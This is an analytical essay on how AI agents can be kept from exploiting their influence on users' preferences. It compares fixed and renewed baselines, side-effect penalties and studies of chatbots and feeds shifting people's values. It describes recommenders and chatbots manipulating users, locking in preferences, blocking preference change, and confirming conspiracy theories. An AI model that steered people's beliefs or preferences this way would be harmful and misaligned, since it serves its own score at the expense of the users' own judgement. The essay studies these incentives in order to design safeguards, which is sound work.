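A budget for influence, like the natural shifts and path-specific objectives, relies on an imaginary person whom the agent never influenced. Designers have to decide when that person diverges from the real user. With a baseline fixed at the start, they diverge when someone switches the agent on. With a baseline renewed at each decision, the imaginary person starts again from the real user each time the agent makes a decision. After ten years, a fixed baseline describes someone who has lived for ten years without the agent, while a renewed baseline describes how the actual user, as they are today, would develop if the agent took its default course from now on.

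### Where the published designs begin

The general path-specific method renews the baseline. For a decision at time *t*, Farquhar and colleagues fill in the person's preferences *n* steps later by drawing them from

**p(Zₜ₊ₙ | sₜ, zₜ), assuming the default policy**

Here sₜ is the actual state of the world at the moment of decision, and zₜ is what the person actually prefers then, whatever caused that preference. The assumed drift rule also starts from zₜ, and the frozen value is zₜ itself.

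Farquhar and colleagues criticise an earlier method by David Krueger and colleagues on this point. That method was meant to stop recommenders from benefiting from their own influence. It trained many recommenders at once and moved each one to a new set of simulated users at every step. Farquhar and colleagues see this as a restricted version of their own method, in which the comparison users drift away after the start "rather than updating to match the starting point of each new decision". They give this drift as the reason the earlier method works badly over many steps.

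Yet one version of their recommender test used a fixed baseline, scoring recommendations throughout by W₀, the users' initial preferences. A recommender scored this way never adapts to a user whose tastes have changed, whereas the agent in the barging example adapts when it finds the person already in the river.

The natural shifts objective also has a fixed baseline, although it allows for preferences that change over time. Carroll and colleagues calculate how the person would have developed from the first step onwards, and changes in the real person do not affect the result. In their 2022 recommender paper, they call initial preferences a "very crude" standard and warn that a system optimised for them alone would actively try to keep people's preferences static.

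### Bob after a single mistake

The two rules agree until something goes wrong. Suppose a system that should leave Bob alone mistakenly shows him conspiracy content at step 1, and he believes it by step 2. If the system then does nothing, he returns to his original outlook by step 3.

With a fixed baseline, the mistake doesn't change the scores. Bob would have kept his original outlook without the system, so doing nothing still scores 10 at every step and the content still scores −100. The system therefore stops at once. Bob, now a believer, rates that step at −100, and then he recovers.

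With a renewed baseline, the calculation at step 2 starts from Bob as a believer. If left alone, he would be a believer for this step and return to his original outlook afterwards. The best plan is therefore to show him the content once more, for 100 points, and then stop. But showing it keeps him a believer, so the calculation at step 3 starts from the same point and produces the same plan. The system therefore keeps showing Bob the content, even though each plan has it stop after one more showing.

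| Step | Bob, fixed baseline | Action | Bob, renewed baseline | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | Content, by mistake | Original | Content, by mistake |
| 2 | Believer | Nothing | Believer | Content |
| 3 | Original | Nothing | Believer | Content |
| 4 | Original | Nothing | Believer | Content |
| 5 | Original | Nothing | Believer | Content |

Judged by Bob's original outlook, the five steps total −60 with the fixed baseline and −500 with the renewed one. Judged by the outlook he actually has at each step, they total −170 with the fixed baseline and 300 with the renewed one.

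Carroll and colleagues report the same pattern for an agent that plans afresh at every step. Under the natural shifts objective, the agent never starts influencing Bob while he has his original outlook, but it keeps influencing him if he already believes. The personal trainer likewise leaves Diana alone while she is tired and keeps nudging her once something has energised her. Renewal doesn't solve the problem in Derek's case. Once he is an unhappy poet, an agent that looks one step ahead leaves him alone, but one that looks further ahead keeps urging him to write, because he would recover his ambition if left alone and the calculation counts the ratings he would then give.

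Neither rule gives the system a reason to make the first mistake, because at step 1 both calculations start from Bob's original outlook and predict that he would keep it. With a renewed baseline, this protection depends on the system scoring each whole plan from one starting point. If designers instead trained it on the sum of its scores at successive steps, each computed from Bob as he was by then, they would recreate the real-time objective. Converting him would score 300 over five steps, and leaving him alone would score 50.

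### Working for a stranger

A fixed baseline protects Bob because it ignores how any user has changed. But an assistant with such a baseline will keep choosing dinners for a meat eater for as long as it runs, even if its user has been happily vegetarian for fifteen years.

The natural shifts formula can also miss changes that the agent didn't cause, because it never revises the probabilities it gave each outlook on the first day. Suppose a woman had a 5% chance of becoming a keen cyclist, and she becomes one in the third year after a friend gives her a bicycle. She now rates a weekend ride at 10, but she would have rated it at −2 if she hadn't become a cyclist. The formula gives (0.05 × 10) + (0.95 × −2) = −1.4, so her assistant plans no rides, although she would have become a cyclist without the assistant too. The path-specific calculation can avoid this error if the model includes the friend's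 gift, because it computes what would have followed the default action given the same chance events.

In another example by Carroll and colleagues, a user who trusts a feed rates clickbait above ordinary news, but seeing clickbait destroys that trust. The default is to show ordinary news, which would leave the trust intact. The natural shifts objective therefore keeps scoring clickbait using the preferences of a user who trusts the feed, and the feed shows clickbait indefinitely to a user who no longer does.

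If designers freeze preferences at their first-day values, the agent may also keep people from changing. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*, after "value lock-in", which describes whole societies whose values stop developing. Their example is the therapy chatbot that encourages unhealthy habits of thought because its user, Charlie, approved of them at the start. It learns to do this in simulated conversations, even those set at a stage when Charlie was bound to start questioning the habits. A baseline fixed on the first day could instead include how Charlie would change without the chatbot's influence. The chatbot could then stop encouraging the habits at that stage, provided the designers had foreseen Charlie's doubts.

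An agent can also prevent a preference change. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot helping a person in a version of the cooking game Overcooked, where players put onions into pots and carry finished soups to a counter. Doing either job makes the player like it more. The player's liking for onions, θ, ranges from 0 to 1. Delivering an onion moves θ halfway to 1, and delivering a soup moves it halfway to 0. The player starts at 0 and enjoys only the soups. One day the player wanders to the far side of the kitchen and could bring back an onion with almost no extra effort, which would help the team's score. But delivering that onion would raise θ to ½, and the player would then want to spend more time on onions. A robot scored by the player's initial preferences gets credit for the player's soups and none for the onions, so it has a reason to block the player from fetching the onion.

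If the change has already happened, the same score gives an agent a reason to reverse it, so an agent serving the past preferences of Bob the believer works to restore a belief he has lost. A developing baseline weakens this incentive only where the person would have changed anyway, while a path-specific agent does not have it.

### Accepting every accident

Renewing the baseline at each decision keeps the agent from serving a hypothetical person whose preferences are very different from the real person's. The vegetarian gets vegetables and the cyclist gets her rides. But the agent also treats any changes it has already made to people as part of who they are.

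Slow drift is harder to notice than one large mistake like the one in Bob's case. Suppose a reader's interest in celebrity gossip stands at 20 out of 100 and would have stayed there. Each week the feed serves her current tastes, and the gossip it includes raises her interest by one point. With a renewed baseline, each week's calculation compares her only with the person she would have been without that week's influence, who is never more than a point away. After a year her interest stands at 72, although the feed never had an incentive to raise it. A fixed baseline would show the 52-point gap, but a renewed baseline would miss it because it keeps no record of where she began.

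This matters less in a stable setting, where accidental influence rarely does harm, because a renewed baseline then passes on little damage. In Farquhar and colleagues' simulated recommender, however, users became more interested in whatever they saw, which is how the gossip reader's taste grows.

Asking people again what they want doesn't solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues point out that designers could periodically retrain an agent on its user's current preferences, but once Bob believes in conspiracy theories, he would answer that he wants more conspiracy content.

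Designers could compromise by renewing the baseline once a year, so that the imaginary person is never more than a year out of date. But an agent that counts points earned after the renewal has a reason to make the person easier to please before it. To remove that reason, designers would have to end each plan at the renewal date, and the agent would then neglect anything whose benefits come later. They could also renew the baseline only for changes that the agent didn't cause, which helps the cyclist but not the vegetarian, whose change the agent caused. To help him too, designers would have to judge his change harmless, and the designs were meant to avoid such judgements.

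The calculation does not distinguish a reader who has drifted into conspiracy theories from one who has drifted into chamber music. A fixed baseline is safer where accidental changes are mostly harmful or hard to reverse, and a renewed baseline is safer where they are mostly harmless. Designers therefore need some view of which preferences are bad for people before they can choose between them, even if they never write that view into the score.

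### The same choice in research on side effects

Researchers met this problem earlier with objects. A robot told to fetch a cup may break a vase on the way, because nobody mentioned the vase. One remedy is to subtract points for differences between the actual world and a baseline world. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Victoria Krakovna and colleagues describe bad incentives that a poor baseline can create. Two of them are *interference*, which means preventing changes that the robot has no business preventing, and *offsetting*, which means undoing the effects of its own work. Household examples show how closely the two fields match:

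| Baseline | What a robot may do | What an agent may do to preferences |
|---|---|---|
| The state at the start | Stop the family from moving the furniture | Hold people to their first-day tastes |
| The state if it had done nothing since the start | Rescue a dying plant as instructed, then let it die, as it would have died anyway | Discourage an interest that it awakened |
| The state if it does nothing now | Leave a running tap on, because the flood is now what happens by default | Go on serving a belief that it caused by mistake |

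Krakovna and colleagues chose the third baseline, which they call stepwise, because it avoids both interference and offsetting. A robot that looks ahead can still count the flood against turning on the tap, but once the tap is running, the robot gains nothing by turning it off.

The comparison is inexact because a side-effect penalty discourages a robot from moving the world away from the baseline, whereas the objectives discussed here use the baseline to rate outcomes. With preferences, the first effect of a bad baseline is therefore that the agent serves the person badly. It leads the agent to steer the person only where the agent's score depends on what the real person does.

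Krakovna and colleagues also found that "doing nothing" can be a poor default. If nobody steers a moving car, it may leave the road, and a robot judged against that outcome is not penalized for damage the crash would have caused anyway. Following the road would be a better default, but they note that such a default is hard to define without tailoring it to the task.

### Without the agent, but with what instead?

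Recommenders have the same difficulty. A feed that does nothing shows an empty page, so most people would read a newspaper, watch television or open a rival's feed instead, and each would affect them differently. Carroll and colleagues point out that to say a system influenced someone, one must answer "relative to what?" In their clickbait example, they chose ordinary news as the default because they expected a feed ranked by readers' votes to show it, and they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

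The random recommender in the 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues removes the system's control over what people see, but it still influences them. In the paper's simulation, the preferences of users who got random posts also drifted, in the opposite direction from those of users of the trained systems.

A company could also compare a new recommender with the one it replaces. This is the easiest default to estimate, since the company already has records of people using the old system. But if the old system made its readers angrier, the new one can keep them just as angry and the comparison will show no influence. A company that makes this comparison at every release is in effect renewing its baseline each time.

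The choice of baseline can determine whether an agent appears to have any influence. Suppose that a reader's interest in politics is now 75 out of 100, and that it would have been 30 without any feed, 45 with random posts and 70 with last year's feed. The new feed has then raised her interest by 45, 30 or 5 points, and each figure is correct for its own baseline.

AI systems have made it much harder to estimate what the first kind of uninfluenced person would want. They are now part of school, work, shopping and the news, so someone without one particular assistant would probably use another. If two rival assistants both make people more impatient, each can treat the other's effect as part of the background, and neither baseline will describe a patient person. Imagining the user's life without any AI doesn't help much, because designers would also have to imagine the user's friends, teachers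 and employers without it. That would be a different society, and designers have little evidence of what this user would want in it.

Even a questionnaire on the first day partly creates the preferences that a frozen baseline then preserves. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that people often work out their preferences while someone is asking about them. For example, they judge a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, though the numbers are equivalent. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preferences were weak or uncertain beforehand.

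The idea of an uninfluenced person is still useful. If an assistant talks a healthy man into taking a useless pill, then under almost any sensible default he would not have taken it. The idea is harder to apply to tastes and opinions that something else would have shaped if the agent hadn't. Carroll and colleagues advise particular caution about influence where the default is especially hard to define.

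### The player missing from the data

Even after designers settle on a default, they must predict how a person would behave if one part of the person's mind stayed as it was and the rest changed. The panda example depends on a system being able to do this, but Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman showed in 2021 how such a prediction can fail. In their example, a mobile game that makes money by selling weapons matches a new player with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The new player loses, blames the defeat on the weapon and buys one.

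Designers can apply the remedy from the click-driven feed and score the matching system on purchases predicted from the player's *original* opinion of the weapons. In the first version of the story, new players know that a plain longsword is as good as a flashy, expensive sword. They learn the same thing about fighting whichever sword their opponent carries, but only the flashy one distorts their opinion. From their original opinion, the system predicts that they will buy the cheaper longsword either way, so it gains nothing by choosing an opponent with the flashy sword.

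In the second version, an expensive mace replaces the flashy sword. It is still no better than the longsword, but players have to handle it differently. Watching an opponent use it therefore changes two things at once, the player's skill and the player's opinion:

| Opponent's weapon | Skill the player picks up | Player's opinion | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword | The two are equal | Longsword |
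| Mace | Mace | The mace is better | Mace |
| Mace, with the original opinion filled in | Mace | The two are equal | Unknown |

The safeguard needs the last row, but the data contain no such player, because everyone who learned to use the mace from an opponent also came to overrate it. The records fit two theories equally well: that players buy what they think is better, which predicts that this player would buy a longsword, and that players buy what they have learned to use, which predicts a mace. If the system adopts the second theory, filling in the old opinion doesn't change its prediction, and it keeps matching new players with opponents who carry maces.

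A few unusual players might fill the gap, but they can also mislead the system. An artist might learn the skill, keep an accurate opinion of the mace and buy it because it looks good. The system would then base its treatment of all players on the artist's choice.

Designers could also treat skill as delicate and fill in the original skill along with the original opinion. The data do contain players with both, but the system then gets no credit for teaching anyone to play. Where possible, an experiment is better. The company could teach some players to use the mace in a practice room, where nobody loses to a mace, and see what they buy.

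Such an experiment is much harder to run on a person's life. Carroll and colleagues suggest learning how people rate things, and how their outlooks change, from a large and varied group. This assumes that people in the same state of mind change in the same ways, and that the group includes every state of mind that matters. With a fixed baseline, the second assumption becomes less plausible every year. After a decade, the agent needs the ratings of someone with the job, friends and skills that it helped its user acquire, but with the tastes of a person who never used it. With a renewed baseline, it needs the ratings of someone who differs from a real user by the effects of a few decisions, and designers are much more likely to find people like that.

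## How far AI systems move people's values and preferences

The search for such people matters only if the agent changes its user's preferences. If it hardly changes them, the user's current and uninfluenced preferences are nearly the same, and it makes little difference which are used to score the agent. Suppose an agent picks a man's dinner by his uninfluenced ratings, and each is within half a point of his current rating for the same dinner. The dinner it picks can then be at most one point worse, by his current ratings, than the best on offer, because he may like the chosen dinner up to half a point less than the agent assumes and another dinner up to half a point more. Each loss is small, but the losses can add up over thousands of dinners.

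Designs that remove an agent's motive to change people's preferences look best if the agent could change them a lot with that motive but changes them little by accident. Accidental changes will still happen, and the more an agent causes, the greater the drawback of these designs.

### Moods, beliefs, values and lasting preferences

Studies of influence measure different things, and some of them matter much more than others for these designs.

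| What changes | Example | How long the person's uninfluenced preferences are out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Mood | A feed leaves a reader angry | Perhaps an evening |
| Belief | A man comes to trust a useless pill | Until someone corrects him, if designers count beliefs as delicate |
| Stated value | A woman ranks ambition higher on a questionnaire | Perhaps only while she is thinking about it |
| Lasting preference | A man goes on confiding in an AI and not in his friends | Every time he has something to confide |

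When a change in a person's preferences wears off, her preferences again match the ones she would have had without the influence, as the angry reader's do by the next morning. But she might give money to a campaign that evening, so an agent that earns a share of donations has a reason to make her angry. The safeguard removes that reason with almost no harm to her, because an agent can spend years serving preferences nobody holds only if the change lasts.

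### Ten minutes with a chatbot

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether a chatbot can shift people's stated values without trying to. Each of 200 American adults advised three strangers with real dilemmas. One stranger, for example, had to choose between taking a better-paid job in another city and staying where his partner wanted to live. After giving each piece of advice, participants read short descriptions of people and rated how much each person resembled them, on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers used these ratings to compare how much weight participants gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, and to social values, such as tradition and care for others.

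Nobody used AI for the first and third dilemmas. For the second, 150 participants talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, 50 with each. The chatbots had instructions to help them think without recommending anything or arguing for any value. The other 50 read a fixed text, written by AI, that set out the considerations in the dilemma. Compared with these readers, all three chatbot groups moved towards personal values:

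| Chatbot | Shift in scale points | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 | 0.37 |

A shift of half a standard deviation would move a typical participant from the middle of the group to about its 69th percentile. Most of the shift came from higher ratings for values such as achievement, while ratings for care for others hardly fell. By the end of the third task, which took about six minutes, the groups' average shifts no longer differed detectably from the readers'.

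The conversations took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, so some of the shift may come from extra time to think. The readers had also seen AI-written text, so the experiment measured what a conversation adds to such text, not AI's whole influence. A single session can't show what happens to someone who has these conversations every day.

Even a shift that lasts minutes can matter if someone makes a decision during it. A man who accepts a distant job at the end of a conversation that briefly changed his priorities has to live with the move after they return to normal. In that case, the preferences he would have had without the conversation are a better guide to what he will want next week.

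Deliberate influence seems to last longer. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgements. According to Rahman and colleagues, the changes lasted for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. The conversations that weakened belief in conspiracy theories for two months were also attempts to persuade. This pattern favours the designs, but the experiments measured different things, so their results can't be compared directly.

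However, some accidental influence may sustain itself. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes two experiments in which people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human for the next such conversation. They chose immediately afterwards, so these experiments can't show whether the preference lasts. But if people act on the choice, each new conversation could renew the preference before it fades.

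### Looking for distorted values in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary use instead of set tasks, analysing 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

A small AI model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest, from "none" to "severe", for their potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. When it rated a conversation moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened. More than 95% of its severity ratings were within one level of a human rater's.

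| What the conversation might distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

The rates were much higher for some topics. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion.

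The finding of no actual value distortions is not evidence that Claude leaves people's values alone. The rating for potential distortion concerns users who hand their moral judgements to the assistant, for example by repeatedly asking whether they were wrong to miss a family event. A conversation counted as an actual distortion only if the user also took on a value from the AI and later regretted or disowned it because of the AI's influence.

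Under the rubric, other changes of value count as genuine development. Signs of this include the person arguing back, feeling clearer or relieved, and reaching a view that fits their deeper commitments. Someone who says "I've decided" is more likely to have developed a value of their own than someone who says "you convinced me".

This is a reasonable way to look for harm, but it doesn't measure the gap between current and uninfluenced preferences. If Claude's arguments had turned a man into a contented vegetarian, the rubric would probably count that as genuine development, while the natural shifts objective would still rate his dinners by the preferences he would have had as a meat eater. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the rubric also misses people who regret a change after the conversation ends or never notice it. Some cases did turn up in a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated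 conversations, and their ratings were well below average.

Because the rubric depends on regret, Bob's new taste for conspiracy content also passes it, as it passed the test based only on whether people approve of a nudge afterwards. If the content was false, Bob would appear in the row for beliefs. Some users in that row had adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed. Most of them kept believing the theories, and some ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions as a result. Users also gave above-average approval to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, which supports the worry that approval is weak evidence of good service.

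### Feeds and their control groups

Experiments on social media feeds follow people for longer. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users of the platform X to spend about seven weeks in 2023 on one of two feeds, assigned at random. One was X's usual feed, in which an algorithm chooses and orders the posts. The other showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. A total of 4,965 people completed the experiment.

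About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand. Among them, those who switched to the algorithmic feed ended up 0.12 standard deviations more conservative in their views on policy and current events than those who stayed. A shift of that size would move a user from the middle of the group to about its 55th percentile. Their party allegiance, hostility towards the other party and satisfaction with life didn't change detectably.

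Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on political views, probably because the algorithm had already led people to follow new accounts, particularly those of conservative activists, and people kept following those accounts. After seven weeks with the algorithm, even a user's chronological feed would have contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts.

Suppose designers take the chronological feed as the default. A baseline renewed at each decision would show almost no influence on a long-standing user of the algorithm, because the experiment suggests that the user's opinions would stay much the same if the algorithm stopped now. A baseline fixed at the start could show the whole shift. One weakness in this evidence is that people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways that made them easier to influence, and Gauthier and colleagues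 could rule this out only for the characteristics they measured.

A longer experiment found smaller effects. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 American election. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings, and everyone else got one of five alternatives, such as a feed with added news or one that favoured posts likely to appeal to both parties. On average, the alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

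People who got the alternative feeds also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The decline was clearest for feeds with added news, which were also among the most effective at reducing hostility. An agent that served only users' current enjoyment would have had a reason to leave the news out.

These effects may understate what feeds do, because the extension didn't work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. But the effects probably don't keep growing at a steady rate. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users adjust to a new algorithm within about three months, and suspect their results show where people settle. If so, the reader whose interest in gossip rises by a point every week for a year is unusual. On political attitudes, at least, most people's current preferences would then be close to their uninfluenced ones, if everyone moved by roughly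 the average amount.

### The average person and this person

A control group can't show how the feed affected each user. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so the control group's later average is a good estimate of what the other group's would have been without the treatment. But each user spent those seven weeks with only one of the feeds, so nobody observed what that user would have thought with the other.

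Among X users who had started on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. These figures are consistent with the algorithm having changed the answers of anywhere from about 6% to about 45% of users. The lower figure assumes that it persuaded some users that the investigations were unacceptable and dissuaded nobody. The higher one assumes that everyone in the 25.2% would otherwise have disagreed, and that another 19.6% would have agreed but for the algorithm. That is hard to believe, but the two percentages don't rule it out. An agent that served the opinions users would have had without the algorithm would act on an outdated opinion for about one user in eighteen in the first case and nearly half of them in the second.

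The chatbot experiment gives some evidence that an average can hide such changes. After the average shift in values had disappeared, the strength of people's priorities still varied less among those who had talked with a chatbot than among the readers.

Comparing smaller groups of similar people helps a little. The effects on X seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents, so a Democrat's uninfluenced opinions were probably close to their current ones. But smaller groups give less certain averages, and Gauthier and colleagues had too few participants to test differences between groups reliably. Even a very narrow group gives only a probability, so the natural shifts objective would again have to average over several sets of preferences the user might have had.

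Control groups are influenced too. Those in the six-month experiment used the platforms' ordinary algorithms, so the comparison shows the effect of changing the ranking, not what people would be like without a feed. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, a 2025 paper, adds that experiments on feeds break a standard assumption because of spillover, where what happens to one user depends on the treatment other users get. If an algorithm makes someone angrier, for example, their friends in the control group may read the angry posts. Experiments that pay people to leave a platform come closer to a default in which the agent does nothing, but those people's friends usually stay on it.

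Designers could measure short-lived changes by experimenting on a single person. They could switch a feature on and off many times and record the user's mood each time. The days without the feature would show what that user is like when uninfluenced, but only if each effect wears off before the next trial. A lasting preference carries over into those days, as the followed accounts did on X, so the method fails for the changes that would keep an agent's picture of its user out of date for years.

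## What the safeguard costs in usefulness

The safeguard's *usefulness cost* is the value a user loses when an agent serves the preferences that user would have had without the agent. Nobody can measure this loss directly for a particular user if those preferences can't be observed. The main attempts to measure it therefore use simulated users, whose preferences the researchers write and can read at any time.

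An agent can score lower without leaving the person worse off. In the barging example, the careful agent gave up the points it would have earned by pushing someone into a river.

### A feed that stayed accurate

Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in a simulated recommender, built by David Krueger and colleagues, with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, small neural networks choose articles for a sample of users and earn a point for every click. A click makes users of that type more loyal, so they visit more often. Users also become slightly more interested in whatever they have just seen. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests, but not their loyalty, as delicate, because they thought it fine for a feed to win loyalty through good service.

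The simulation ran for 2,000 steps. The networks learned to predict what users would like, and every ten steps copies of the best-scoring networks replaced the worst. This selection can reward manipulation, because a network scores well if its users have become more predictable. The researchers changed the score used for selection. One version used the users' initial interests, another used the interests they would have developed from seeing random articles, and a third assumed each user type's favourite topic would grow slightly stronger at every step. Each version ran 100 times from different random starting points.

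All three versions slowed the drift in users' interests, and the random-article baseline did slightly better than the others. The networks were about as accurate as unprotected ones, and training time increased by less than 15%.

On these figures, the safeguard barely reduces usefulness to users, but the test was mild. The safeguard affected which networks survived, while each network kept learning from users as they actually were, so its recommendations could keep up with changes in taste. An assistant that chose every dinner by the preferences its user would have had without its influence would not adjust to those changes.

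The test also shows that accurate recommendations can cause drift. An accurate recommender tends to change users' interests faster than a random one because it shows people the same topics more often. Krueger and colleagues' remedy, which moves networks between groups of users, slowed learning at first and so reduced drift. Later it made the networks more accurate, and interests drifted more. In a world like this, designers who wanted to keep users' tastes from changing would have to accept worse recommendations. Path-specific objectives avoid this trade-off by letting the drift happen.

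### Users on a circle

In their 2022 simulation, Carroll and colleagues found a clearer drop in engagement. They represent a user's taste and each item as directions on a circle. An item scores 1 if it points the same way as the user's taste, 0 if it is at right angles and −1 if it points the opposite way. At each step the recommender chooses one of six kinds of feed, and the user has to pick an item from it. Users expect future feeds to resemble the current one, and their tastes tend to move towards what those feeds would satisfy.

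The users start with tastes around 130°. Carroll and colleagues made tastes near 270° especially rewarding for the recommender by having users there choose less randomly. If users see a random feed, their tastes mostly drift towards 80°, and the researchers call the resulting preferences "natural". An unprotected system that plans for long-term engagement pushes users towards 270°.

The protected system also considers how the items would have suited the user's other possible preferences. It maximises the expected total, over all steps, of

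**r(current preferences) + r(initial preferences) + r(natural preferences)**

where r is the score that the item the user actually picked gets from each set of preferences. The researchers gave the three scores equal weight. They also trained short-sighted systems, which consider only the next pick:

| Preferences used for scoring | Short-sighted, unprotected | Short-sighted, protected | Long-term, unprotected | Long-term, protected |
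|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 6.20 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | 3.61 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | 2.01 | 3.10 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

For the long-term system, protection reduces engagement, measured by current preferences, from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. The other two scores rise sharply. They were so low without protection because an item that perfectly suits someone with a taste at 270° scores −0.77 by a taste at 130° and −0.98 by a taste at 80°.

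The short-sighted system improved on all three scores when the researchers added the penalty, but this doesn't show that systems can be protected without losing usefulness. The short-sighted system considers only its next pick, so it wasn't maximising its total to begin with, and Carroll and colleagues describe its behaviour under the penalty as somewhat arbitrary. In these results, the loss of engagement depends on which system the protected one replaces. A company that already uses a short-sighted system would lose only 0.43 points of engagement by switching to the protected long-term one.

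Two features of the set-up limit how far designers can generalize from the 30% figure. Current preferences still carry a third of the weight in the protected system's score, so a system scored only on natural preferences might lose more engagement. The researchers also chose conditions in which manipulation increases engagement. Where manipulation increases it less, protection would probably sacrifice less engagement.

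### Engagement that a system creates for itself

The scores of 7.49 and 5.28 are hard to compare because each system is scored against preferences it helped to form. Some of the unprotected system's lead may come from having made its users' preferences easier to satisfy.

Under the simulation's rules, making users more decisive could account for the unprotected system's whole lead in engagement. A user at 80° chooses fairly randomly, so their picks from a feed with equal amounts of every kind of item score about 0.45 on average. A user at 270° chooses more decisively and averages about 0.86 from the same feed. Over ten picks, the length of the histories used to train the researchers' user model, the difference comes to about 4 points, which is more than the measured drop in engagement of 2.21. The published scores don't show how much of the lead came from this effect.

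Someone who thinks only current preferences matter can reply that decisive users do end up with items that suit them better. Bykvist's method, which rates each life by the preferences of the person living it, would use both figures unadjusted if they are on the same scale. On that view, protection leaves users 2.21 points worse off, although it leaves them 6.29 points better off when judged by the preferences they started with.

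A cleaner test would compare what the protected system picks for a user with what it would have picked based on that same user's current preferences, before either choice had time to change those preferences. The difference would measure how much usefulness is lost by serving the wrong preferences, without crediting any system for changing people.

Lower engagement may even be what users want. Mollabagher (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, models people who react to a platform's influence on their opinions. Under some conditions, they prefer a policy that adapts to limit this influence, both at first and in the long run, even though they consume less content. The result is theoretical, but it shows that clicks can fall when a platform serves its users better.

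### The cost as a company would estimate it

A real company can't read its users' preferences and has to infer them from behaviour. To imitate this, Carroll and colleagues trained a model on 7,500 simulated histories, which recorded only what each user saw and picked. They supplied the rule by which preferences lead to picks, and the model had to learn how preferences change. Its estimates for the long-term systems can be set beside the true scores:

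| Preferences used for scoring | Unprotected: true | Unprotected: estimated | Protected: true | Protected: estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.58 | 5.28 | 5.42 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 1.28 | 6.21 | 5.57 |
| Natural | −1.09 | 2.05 | 4.57 | 3.88 |

A company that relied on this model would expect protection to reduce engagement by 0.16 points, when the true reduction is 2.21. It would also underestimate the benefit as measured by natural preferences, expecting a gain of 1.83 when the true gain is 5.66. The model still ranks the protected system higher on the total of the three scores, so it is good enough for choosing between these two systems. But it would be a poor guide to whether a given amount of protection is worth the lost engagement.

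The estimate by natural preferences was off by 3.14 points for the unprotected system, which had changed its users more, and by 0.69 points for the protected one. With two systems, this may not be a general pattern. If it is, designers will know less about what people would have wanted the more an agent has changed them.

The errors did less harm in training. The protected system's true total was 15.52 when the researchers trained it on users simulated by the learned model, and 16.05 when they trained it on the original simulated users. Real people are likely to be harder to model. Carroll and colleagues expect real people's preferences to depend on beliefs about the world, whereas the simulated users had beliefs only about what their feed would contain.

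### When the agent may change nothing

The strictest design, which serves current preferences but may not alter their course, tries to make current and uninfluenced preferences the same. In the notation that Carroll and colleagues use in their 2024 paper, it maximises the real-time objective

**E[ Σₜ Rθₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]**

subject to the condition

**P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) = P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | do nothing)**

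The condition says that every possible sequence of preferences must be exactly as likely under the agent's policy π as it would be if the agent did nothing. An agent that meets it has little reason to serve outdated preferences, but it may have very little left to do. Carroll and colleagues worked out the best policy for five examples and added their own verdicts:

| Example | Strict design | Verdict | Natural shifts objective | Verdict |
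|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob and conspiracy content | Does nothing | Desirable | Does nothing | Desirable |
| Derek the poet | Does nothing | Desirable | Urges him to write | Undesirable |
| The clickbait feed | Shows ordinary news | Desirable | Shows clickbait | Undesirable |
| Diana on the sofa | Does nothing | Roughly acceptable | Does nothing | Roughly acceptable |
| Charlie's water | Does nothing | Roughly acceptable | Makes him anxious | Hard to judge |

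In four of the five examples, the strict design allows the agent only to do nothing. In the fifth, the agent shows ordinary news, which is the default there. The strict design therefore never improves on the default, although Carroll and colleagues find the result at least roughly acceptable in all five.

These examples can't show how much good the rule would prevent in practice. Carroll and colleagues built them to expose bad influence, and in each one the agent's alternatives to the default change the person. A tutor or physiotherapist under the same rule would have to leave people's attitudes exactly as they would have been under the default, however welcome a change might be. An assistant that pays bills could do more, because paying a bill usually has little effect on anyone's preferences. But the rule requires exact equality, so the assistant would break it if reliable payments made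 someone even slightly less anxious about money.

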